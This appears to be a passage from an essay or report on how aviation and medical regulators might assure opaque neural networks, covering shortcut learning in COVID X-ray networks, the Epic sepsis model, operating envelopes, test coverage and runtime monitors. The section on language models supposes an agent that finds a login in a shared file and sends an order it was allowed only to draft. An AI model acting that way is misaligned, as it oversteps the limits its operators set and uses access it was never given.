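Each of the 46 entries in those patients' records had a meaning of its own, but a reader can learn nothing about a runway from one pixel's brightness until a program combines it with neighbouring pixels. Those combinations make networks hard to follow. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace opaque ones, so finding runways may not require an opaque model. Before accepting an opaque runway finder, an authority could fairly ask its maker to build the best readable one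 it can and compare the two. If the readable one does as well, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

### X-ray networks that relied on the labels

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

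| Source of the training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC on images from the other source |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second collection | 0.995 | 0.70 |

In the first collection, 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources could therefore distinguish positive images from negative ones. The differences included the small letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side.

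DeGrave and colleagues first made heat maps, which often highlighted those markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. They then edited images to test whether the network relied on these features. For one positive X-ray, the network's output corresponded to odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the patient had COVID-19. When they replaced the X-ray's marker, a letter, with one from a negative image, the odds fell by a factor of about 280, to about 79 to 1. The network would still have classified the image as positive. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

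This test provides causal evidence that a heat map alone cannot, although the researchers altered the input and not the network's internal signals. To check whether complexity caused the problem, they also tested simpler models, including logistic regression. These lost as much accuracy on outside images, so using a simpler model does not protect against misleading data.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but their results support a weaker conclusion, since ordinary testing at another hospital showed that these networks were unfit without explaining why. They are right, though, that outside testing can miss a shortcut if the same cue is present at both hospitals. If men everywhere are more likely than women to test positive, a network could gain accuracy by recognising a patient's sex and still score well in every test.

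Explanations can miss misleading cues too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a later search for such cues in four collections of COVID X-rays. The researchers trained separate models, called detectives, each to respond to one cue. If a detective could tell positive from negative images, its cue was present. They found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one public collection and none in three that medical professionals had curated. But each detective can find only the cue it was trained on, so one trained on sharpness would miss a suspicious letter on an X-ray.

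### Why a pill travels better than a prediction

Aspirin is the same molecule in Michigan as in Oregon, and the body's response to it changes little over decades. A trial in one place is therefore decent evidence about patients elsewhere, even without a known mechanism. That evidence has limits because, as London notes, ordinary patients often differ from those in trials. But a prediction model also depends on how each hospital orders tests, writes records and treats people, and those practices vary much more than biology does.

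A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates the difference. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUC was 0.63. The abstract on a co-author's page reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model identified 183 septic patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, so it added little to what the staff already knew.

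Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers criticized the company's definition of sepsis rather than its analysis. He said Epic had used billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. A high score against that definition therefore doesn't show that the tool is useful.

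Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, so at its worst the model did slightly worse than guessing. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

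Epic's first version was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model, so its failure can't be blamed on the opacity of neural networks. Outsiders could not inspect it because the company treated it as proprietary. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* counts proprietary models as black boxes too. Disclosure would fix this kind of opacity without any advance in interpretability research.

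Epic's second version, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, which are much harder to interpret, and engineers adjust it to each hospital's past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed both versions through 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. To compare the versions fairly, they set each one's alert threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

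| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The less readable version was better at every site, which fits London's view that readability is a poor substitute for accuracy. But the threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A Michigan hospital that used Emory's threshold would miss many more patients. A drug whose dose varied this much between hospitals would need new tests at each one.

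The developer considers the second version's scores unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, and up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site met the criteria under those conditions. The 2026 study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

The comparison with medicine only partly holds for a landing system. Runway geometry is as stable as biology, and airports follow common rules for markings, but cameras, weather, construction work and the surrounding land vary more. A maker would need to test the network wherever those differences could affect its performance, because good results at one group of airports would not show that it works at others.

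### Randomised trials of medical AI

The practice London defends should include trials, because his conclusion depends on them. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to the new method or to a comparison group. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a difference in outcomes is good evidence that the method caused it.

The best example comes from breast screening, where the Swedish MASAI trial assigned women either to the usual reading of their X-rays by two radiologists or to a reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

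*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the trial's interim results for 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading. The ratio of the detection rates was 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5), so the difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed no sign that AI support made detection worse. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

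Later results were stronger. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from 2026, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading work. The rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, was 12% lower with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed this comparison to show only that AI was no worse. The interval cancer rate matters because finding more tumours is of little use if they would never have harmed anyone.

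This is London's argument at its strongest. The trial showed that radiologists who used the software found more cancers, and nobody had to explain the software's scores to establish that. But a radiologist read every examination, so the trial gives no evidence about software that reads alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

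Evidence of this quality is also scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, but most hospital uses of AI are in other areas. Even in breast screening, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers work published up to 2025, traces the proof of higher detection to one randomised trial in one country with one AI system. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model with much less evidence. London's argument may justify using the opaque tools that have passed such trials, but it does not extend to the rest.

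A trial result also does not automatically apply to the next version of the software. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were nearly equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. In a programme like MASAI, the score also determines how many radiologists read an X-ray, so a new version changes which women get a second reader. The original trial did not measure the effect of that change.

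Aviation would struggle to copy the method. The MASAI trial compared AI with a practice that misses some cancers, and screening tens of thousands of women finds enough cases to detect a difference. Crews and existing automatic systems land airliners so reliably that a trial of similar size would probably record no accidents in either group.

### What the American regulator accepts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates many AI programs as medical devices, accepts a wider range of evidence than London recommends. A maker can often use the 510(k) route by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which does not normally require a randomised trial. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can go through the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

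In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as covering what makers should submit and how they should design, develop and maintain a device. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists its main expectations: makers should describe the model's architecture, validate its performance across representative groups of patients, deal with bias early, and monitor the device in use for drift, a gradual loss of performance as patients or practices change. In early 2026 the final version was still on the FDA's list of planned guidance.

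These expectations would address much of what went wrong with the sepsis model and the X-ray networks, but they do not amount to mechanistic understanding. Someone can know how a network's layers connect without knowing why it responds to a letter in the corner of an X-ray. EASA, by contrast, has included explainability in its plans for aviation.

The FDA has a more settled policy on changes. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one, though changes outside the plan can still require one. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the final guidance to December 2024, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*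 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the version the agency issued in August 2025.

Such a plan suits a model that developers improve by retraining, because the maker and the regulator agree on the tests before anyone sees the results. Its weakness is that both have to anticipate what might get worse. A retrained X-ray network could pass every agreed test and still have learned a new cue that none of those tests would reveal. A hospital has some chance of noticing if a radiologist checks each image. The runway-finding network could change in the same way, and an autopilot would follow the new version from its first landing.

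## Whether an operating envelope can replace an explanation

An operating envelope is the declared set of conditions in which people may use a system. Aircraft have such limits, and a drug's label is similar: it lists the patients and doses for which the maker has evidence, even if nobody can explain how the drug works. If the runway-finding network worked reliably everywhere inside its envelope and never operated outside it, an authority might reasonably stop asking how it works.

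### From the flight envelope to two layers

An aeroplane's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. These limits depend on one another. Engineers measure load as n, the lift on the wings divided by the aeroplane's weight, which is 1 in straight and level flight and 2 in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. An aeroplane that stalls at speed V₁ when n is 1 has a stall speed under load of

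V = V₁ × √n.

An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in straight and level flight stalls at about 141 knots in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. A pilot who knew only the lowest and highest permitted speeds would not know enough to turn safely.

Developers of self-driving cars introduced the related idea of an operational design domain (ODD), according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023). A robotaxi's ODD might include certain streets in one city, day and night, but exclude snow.

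EASA's guidance for aviation defines an operational domain (OD) for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learned part. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the terms are easy to confuse, because the car industry uses "ODD" for the operating conditions of the whole system.

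EASA wants the second layer because conditions written for a whole aircraft lack the detail that developers need to select training data. A pilot can use "daylight, with at least five kilometres of visibility" to decide when to use the landing guidance, but a developer can't work out from it how dark or blurred an image can be before the network needs training on similar images.

### How engineers write a domain

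Kaakai and colleagues sort the conditions into three groups. Environmental conditions include rain, temperature and, for a camera, brightness and blur. Operational conditions include altitude and speed. System health conditions include whether the function must keep working after a sensor fails. Engineers specify a range for each condition and, where it matters, how often each value occurs.

One example is a learned component for take-off. Its specification covers speeds from zero to Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound, and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. But heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the designers meant to include them, the component might encounter speeds up to Mach 0.5 in service. There is also too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model, so the model's own range has to start at sea level. The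 specified range, the range in service and the range supported by the data therefore all differ, and the component needs some other way to handle take-offs from below sea level.

Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a method for getting from a general idea of a system to a detailed domain:

1. Describe the users, their tasks and how they will operate the system, including what happens outside its intended conditions.
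2. Write a table of operating conditions for the whole system.
3. Break the system into functions and identify those that a learned model will perform.
4. Derive a finer table for the learned part, with ranges and distributions.
5. Use that table to help choose the model's inputs and structure.

They applied the method to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to save memory, and report that the method produced a more detailed domain than others had written for the same use.

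Both methods rely on experts to decide what goes in the tables. Experts can often give a sensible range for one condition, but the ways in which conditions affect each other are much harder to state in advance, especially when they involve weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore derive the domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded point xᵢ gets a bell-shaped curve. With a single condition, such as the sun's height, the curve is

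aᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2s²),

where s sets its width. The curve equals 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 further away. The method combines all N curves into one score:

A(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x)).

A new condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose the sun was at 10 and 14 degrees in the recorded flights, the curve width is 2 degrees and the threshold is 0.5. A sun height of 12 degrees scores 0.85 and is inside the domain, while 18 degrees scores 0.14 and is outside. If the developers also have examples they know should be outside, the method narrows the nearby curves until those examples score low enough.

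An operating domain built from recorded data on several conditions can have gaps in the middle. If the records include low sun on dry runways and high sun on wet ones, but no low sun on wet ones, the domain can exclude that combination without anyone writing a rule. The same data also always produce the same domain. But the domain marks where records exist, not necessarily where the network works, and people still choose which conditions to record.

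### An envelope for the runway-finding network

The table below is an illustrative envelope for the network, loosely based on the limits of Daedalean's system. It assumes a camera with f = 1,000 in the distance formula given earlier.

| Condition | Whole system | Learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | 2 to 0.3 nautical miles | Runway appears 5 to 81 pixels wide |
| Runway | Paved, 18 to 45 metres wide, in the database | Both long edges visible |
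| Light | Sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon | Average image brightness of 60 to 200 on a scale from 0 to 255 |
| Visibility | At least 5 kilometres | Runway differs from its surroundings by at least 15 brightness levels |
| Surface | Dry or wet, without snow | Dry in about 80% of approaches, wet in 20% |
| Bank angle | Up to 10 degrees | Horizon tilted by up to 12 degrees |
| Equipment | Camera and database working | No more than 20 dead pixels |

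The pixel range follows from the distances and runway widths. An 18-metre runway two nautical miles away appears about 5 pixels wide, and a 45-metre runway at 0.3 nautical miles appears 81 pixels wide. The learned part has a wider bank-angle range than the whole system, which gives it some margin.

Separate ranges are not enough, so the envelope also needs rules for combinations:

- If the runway is wet and the sun is within 30 degrees of the camera's direction, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon.
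- If visibility is below 8 kilometres, guidance starts at 1 nautical mile instead of 2.

An operating envelope that set a minimum image brightness might have prevented the missed runway on the evening flight in Florida, when the camera's pictures were too dark. A rule about the sun's height could have allowed that approach.

The river with two bridges is harder to exclude. The system tracked it during cruise, well outside the distances in the table. But the table has no row for things that look like runways, so a similar river near an airport, on a clear afternoon, could meet every condition in it. The river would be the right width in pixels, have two visible edges and contrast well with its banks.

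### The declared domain as a proxy

Engineers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour back to requirements as they can with ordinary code. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its next guidance, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft, reports that EASA calls the operational domain (OD) and the operational design domain (ODD) together a "proxy" for traceability. Instead of tracing an output to a particular rule, engineers could show that it occurred within the conditions for which they had declared the system fit.

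In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that breaking requirements down into smaller ones may not fully describe how a learned system behaves. It asks instead for evidence that the system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

A declared operating domain gives a reason to think that particular test results apply to a particular flight. It loses some of what traceability provides, because knowing that an approach took place in daylight with good visibility does not reveal an unwanted function, such as treating rivers as runways.

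Some pilots are unlikely to accept an operating envelope in place of an explanation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the pilots' association ECA, which wants the workings of AI systems to be transparent and open to scrutiny and considers "black box" systems unsuitable.

An envelope can do the work of an explanation only if five premises hold:

1. The listed conditions capture what affects the network's performance.
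2. The test data represent those conditions.
3. Good average results do not hide a set of conditions in which the network does badly.
4. If the aircraft leaves the envelope, the system or the pilot notices.
5. Something safe then happens.

Noticing an exit from the envelope and responding to it are mainly jobs for monitors, backups and pilots. Even if they do this perfectly, the network can still fail inside the envelope, so the safety case for the network still depends on the list of conditions and the tests.

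### Conditions that nobody listed

Kaakai and colleagues define an operational domain as all the foreseeable conditions in which a product should work. But some conditions are hard to foresee, as Airbus found with the spikes in the A330's sensor data.

Kaakai and colleagues also use the term "novelty" for data that are inside the domain only because its description lacks a condition, such as a river near an airport. The developers could add a row that excludes straight rivers with bridges, but canals, motorways and long factory roofs might cause the same error. To write the right row, they would need to know which features make the network detect a runway where there is none, and that is a large part of the explanation the envelope was supposed to replace.

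An operating envelope can leave out some conditions if engineers have good reason to think they matter little. No flight envelope has a limit for dead insects on a wing, for example. They slightly change how an aeroplane flies, but pilots can ignore them because engineers understand airflow well enough to know that the effect is usually small. Nobody has equally good grounds for deciding which details of an image won't affect a vision network's output. Few people would have listed the letter in the corner of a chest X-ray as an operating condition, yet it strongly affected the output of one COVID-19 network.

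Developers can partly test whether a list of operating conditions is complete. Suppose they photograph 500 separate approaches at each of 20 airports, all at midday in clear weather, and the network misplaces the runway in 20 of the 10,000 images. If the listed conditions capture what matters, there should be about one error per airport. If 15 of the errors come from a single airport, something not on the list is affecting the network. The developers can then look for it in the photographs.

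This test finds a missing condition only if that condition varies within the data. If none of the 20 airports has a river with two bridges nearby, the errors will look scattered and the list will seem complete. Even a partial explanation of the network's internal workings can improve the envelope, because it might reveal the problem sooner. If engineers found that the network responds strongly to any pale strip between two dark bars, they would know to photograph some rivers with bridges.

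### Whether the test data fill the envelope

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD, but does not specify how complete that coverage must be. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to measure it. They divide each condition into intervals, so that each combination of intervals forms a cell. After removing impossible or irrelevant cells, they calculate

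coverage = cells with at least one test / all remaining cells.

Coverage must equal 1. Otherwise the method gives the developers a list of empty cells, which they can turn into new tests.

Stefani and colleagues tried this on a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the difference in height into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. Those four conditions alone give

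100 × 32 × 32 × 60 = 6,144,000 cells.

The database held 1.97 million recorded situations, enough to fill at most about a third of the cells. The method used the physics of the encounter to reduce the number of cells. For example, if another aircraft is far above and the closest approach is only seconds away, the two can no longer collide. This reduced the space to verify by about 60% while keeping every combination that matters for safety.

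Merging conditions to reduce the number of cells is not always safe. For example, combining the type and intensity of precipitation into one condition would be a mistake if the network handles heavy rain but not light snow. Stefani and colleagues recommend checking that merging conditions doesn't hide such a difference, which requires some knowledge of how the network responds to each condition.

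The envelope for the runway-finding network is also much harder to fill. It has six numerical conditions, counting the sun's direction, and the runway can be dry or wet, so dividing each numerical condition into ten intervals gives two million cells. For a collision-avoidance system, the numbers that define a cell are also the system's inputs, so two situations in the same small cell are nearly identical. But two photographs with the same sun, haze and distance can show different towns, trees and rivers, so one photograph may not represent the others in its cell.

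Test images can also "represent" real flights by matching their mix of conditions, but then rare cells will be nearly empty. If the developers instead fill every cell equally, they have to weight the results by how often each cell occurs, and they may have only a rough estimate for the rare ones.

Mistakes in the records can make coverage look better than it is. If someone enters a distance of 3,000 feet as 3,000 metres, the image goes into a cell for a runway more than three times as far away. Kaakai and colleagues point out that such errors are difficult to detect because the false value looks normal. Deriving the envelope from data creates a different problem, because the method draws the boundary around the recorded conditions. It is then easy to show that the data fill the envelope, but this adds no evidence about other conditions that pilots will meet.

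Even complete and accurate coverage doesn't show that the network works. One correct result in a cell is weak evidence, since a network that is wrong half the time there would still pass a single test half the time. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat coverage as necessary but not as a guarantee of correct behaviour.

### One bad cell in a thousand

Suppose an envelope has 1,000 equally likely cells. In one of them the network fails half the time. In the other 999 it fails on 0.01% of images. The average failure rate is

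(1 × 50% + 999 × 0.01%) / 1,000 ≈ 0.06%.

A network with this average would easily meet a requirement of at most one error in 1,000 images. But 83% of its errors come from a single cell, where it fails at more than 800 times the average rate.

Developers can easily find this pocket if they have drawn the cells in the right places. With ten independent images in each cell, they would expect about five errors in the bad cell and one error in all the others combined. The chance that the bad cell produces no errors is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. But if they have not recorded the condition that defines the bad cell, they would see about six errors among 10,000 images, with no obvious connection between them.

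Smaller pockets of failure are much harder to find. Suppose the network always fails in one hundredth of one cell and works everywhere else. A test using ten images from that cell would miss the problem about 90% of the time. The failure would affect about one approach in 100,000, assuming conditions stay the same throughout each approach. That rate is at the limit for a major failure condition but 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

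Milder weaknesses also take many more images to detect. To be 95% confident that the network fails on less than 1% of images in one cell, developers need to test it on 299 independent images from that cell and see no errors. For the two million cells of the runway envelope, they would need about 600 million images.

Stefani and colleagues recommend smaller cells for the conditions that matter most to safety, because large cells can hide gaps and small ones take more work to cover. This is sensible, but developers must already know which conditions those are. Halving the intervals for all six numerical conditions would multiply the number of cells by 64, and it still might not separate runways near rivers from the rest.

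### Why aeroplanes need fewer test points

Flight tests of a new airliner don't cover every combination of speed, weight and altitude either. Engineers can still approve the combinations between those tested because they know the physics that connects them.

The stall speed formula shows how this works. Suppose test pilots measure only two points, a stall speed of 100 knots at n = 1 and 141.4 knots at n = 2. A straight line between these points predicts 120.7 knots at n = 1.5, while the formula gives 122.5. The engineers can also calculate the largest possible mistake without testing any point in between. For a smooth curve, the error of a straight line between two points is at most

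M × h² / 8,

where h is the distance between the points and M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative, which measures how quickly its slope changes. Here h is 1 and M is 25, so the error cannot exceed about 3.1 knots anywhere between the two tests.

Engineers also know from physics where such estimates become unreliable. Near the speed of sound, the airflow can change sharply with a small increase in speed. High speed can also cause flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy the wing. Test crews therefore approach those conditions in small steps.

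The developers of the runway-finding network have no such formula for what happens between two levels of haze. They might find that errors rise smoothly as haze thickens, and they could use that pattern to plan further tests. But they don't know M, so they cannot rule out a sudden jump in errors between two tested levels.

Mathematicians can calculate limits on how fast a network's output changes as the pixels in its input image change, but for large networks these limits are usually too loose to be useful. Even a tight limit would not guarantee similar outputs from similar viewpoints, because a slight change in viewpoint can bring a river into the picture and change thousands of pixels. A network's output depends on the whole image, whereas an aeroplane's lift depends mostly on a few quantities that engineers can measure.

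### A failure inside the domain

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, recalled its driving software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. American drivers must normally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing the road.

The Waymo cars that illegally passed stopped school buses were on ordinary streets where the company already carried passengers, so a warning that triggered only when a car left its operating domain would not have helped. A longer list of conditions probably would not have helped either, since anyone designing a car for American streets already expects school buses. The failure looks more like poor performance in one situation that good results elsewhere had hidden. Stopped school buses make up a tiny part of city driving, and passing one illegally seldom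 causes a crash, so the cars could have had an excellent crash rate despite the problem.

An operating envelope can be a good way to deal with a weakness, but only after someone has discovered it. The maker of the runway-finding network could prohibit landings on wet runways in low sun until a better version is ready, and the pilot can check the forecast and the sun's position before take-off. A robotaxi company could keep its cars away from certain streets when school buses are running, though buses can turn up elsewhere.

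### Where the substitution works

An operating envelope can best replace an explanation when a system has a few numerical inputs. In the Safety Nets study of collision avoidance, the conditions listed in the envelope were the network's actual inputs, the tests covered every grid point, and the stored corrections left no pockets of bad outputs among those points. An explanation of the network would have added little assurance about its behavior at those points.

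For a camera, the argument supports much weaker claims. If a maker tests the network on 10,000 independent approaches that match real use and none produces misleading guidance, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An authority might accept that limit for a display that a pilot uses in clear weather, if the pilot can reliably notice a mistake and the hazard assessment rates the consequences as minor. The limit is about 300,000 times too high for an autopilot whose mistakes would be catastrophic. Drawing the envelope more carefully would make the result more trustworthy, but closing the gap would still require far more evidence or other protection.

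Restricting the envelope can help more if it simplifies the images. A maker could seek approval for one airport, with a fixed camera, in dry weather around midday. Its developers could photograph the surroundings from every permitted approach path and check every river and road in view. They still could not explain the network, but far fewer things in the images could surprise them. New buildings, roadworks and parked aircraft would require fresh checks.

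### General-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model takes and produces text, and its users decide what to use it for. They might use the same model to summarise a maintenance manual and to calculate a landing distance.

The main obstacle to writing an envelope for such a model is that nobody has a useful list of the conditions that make a text request difficult. Developers can at least describe a landing image by conditions that often affect its difficulty, such as haze and the height of the sun. They can do this even though there are far more possible camera images than 100-word sequences, of which a 50,000-word vocabulary allows about 10^470. A text request's length, language and subject are easy to record, but two requests can match on all three and differ greatly in difficulty. For example, a pilot might ask for the landing distance on a wet runway, then ask again with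 one brake out of service. The second request adds only a few words, but the model could answer the first correctly and get the second dangerously wrong.

A model's uses are just as hard to list. Developers can test it on the tasks they expect, but users often find others after release. No test set can represent a use nobody has thought of, and no one can estimate how often it will occur.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's 2026 draft includes large language models and cautiously allows ready-made ones in applications with strict limits on criticality. The draft excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task, as outside what "can presently be certified".

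A language model that can send messages, run programs or change files may leave its permitted scope through its own actions, whereas the runway-finding network cannot cause the haze it encounters. The language model's developers therefore have to show that it will stay within that scope as well as that it works there. Suppose a model is allowed to draft an order for a spare part but not to send it. If it finds the login for the ordering system in a shared file and sends the order itself, it has left its permitted scope, even though the request was ordinary.

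Engineers can still define an envelope for a language model if they give it a narrow job. Suppose a model takes a pilot's spoken request and selects one of 40 checklists to display. Nobody can list everything a pilot might say, so most of the protection comes from limiting what the model can do. Engineers can assess the harm from showing each of the 40 checklists at the wrong time, and the pilot can check the model's choice by reading the title on the screen.

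## Monitors, backup systems and human pilots as protection against unknown failures

An operating envelope does not protect against unforeseen failures inside it. Engineers can add some protection without explaining the network by limiting the harm its mistakes can do, just as Boeing limited the harm from a battery failure on the 787 by putting the battery in a steel enclosure. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design that keeps any unexpected behavior in a learned component from affecting safety.

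Engineers call this runtime assurance because it relies on checks during the flight as well as evidence collected beforehand. If it works well enough, an authority could approve the runway-finding network even if no one had anticipated that rivers with bridges could make it fail.

### A simple guard for a complicated component

Most runtime assurance follows a design from the late 1990s, the Simplex architecture. It has four parts:

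- a complex function, which does the job well but which nobody can verify to the usual standard
- a monitor, which watches for danger
- a backup, which performs less well but keeps the aircraft safe
- a switch, which gives the backup control when the monitor detects danger

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that the guard does not depend on how the complex function works, which could be a neural network or a human pilot. Verifying the guard gets no harder as the network grows, and developers do not have to repeat the verification each time they retrain the network.

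Airliners already use a version of this design. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the flight envelope of the simpler design.

The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in drones, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-stage assurance for functions that makers cannot certify by traditional methods. One of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. ASTM also notes that the approach will not suit every use.

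Engineers must still produce the difficult safety evidence, but for the guard instead of the complex function. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and backup need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed without them. For an autopilot that lands passengers, that is level A. A few hundred lines of ordinary code can meet that level, but a second neural network would have the same problems as the one it guards.

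They also describe a rule that every point where the complex function may operate must have a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the maker must develop it or prohibit operation at that point.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex function, and only if the backup and the decision logic execute correctly in every control cycle. If all three run on the same computer, a crash of that computer would defeat the protection.

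*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes one of these demands by not requiring advance proof that the backup is safe. Its system instead checks the backup's proposed path during operation. If a new path fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed. Safety still depends on the check being correct. In one case study, neural networks keep groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

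### The last moment to intervene

A monitor that waits until the aircraft crosses a safety limit is usually too late. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. The highest speed from which a car can still stop is

v = √(2 × a × d),

where a is the braking deceleration and d is the distance to the wall. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and 100 metres to go, the limit is 40 metres per second. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the car covers another 20 metres before the brakes work, so the monitor has to act earlier.

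The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same reasoning to fighter jets. The pilot is the complex function, and an intervention works as follows:

1. The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
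3. As long as the path clears the buffer, the pilot keeps control.
4. When the path touches the buffer, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre.
5. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times from another aircraft, telling him to recover. At about the third call, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

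That dive averaged at least 900 feet per second, so small delays matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system needs one second to detect the danger and switch, another second to roll the wings level, and 4,000 feet for the pull-up. The last height at which it can act is

2 × 900 + 4,000 = 5,800 feet above the ground.

If the designers set the trigger at 6,800 feet, the aircraft has a margin of 1,000 feet, or 1.1 seconds. A two-second delay in position data would exceed that margin.

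A larger margin would be safer in that dive but would cause more unnecessary interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Because the system can't prevent collisions when it is off, the designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

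### The service record

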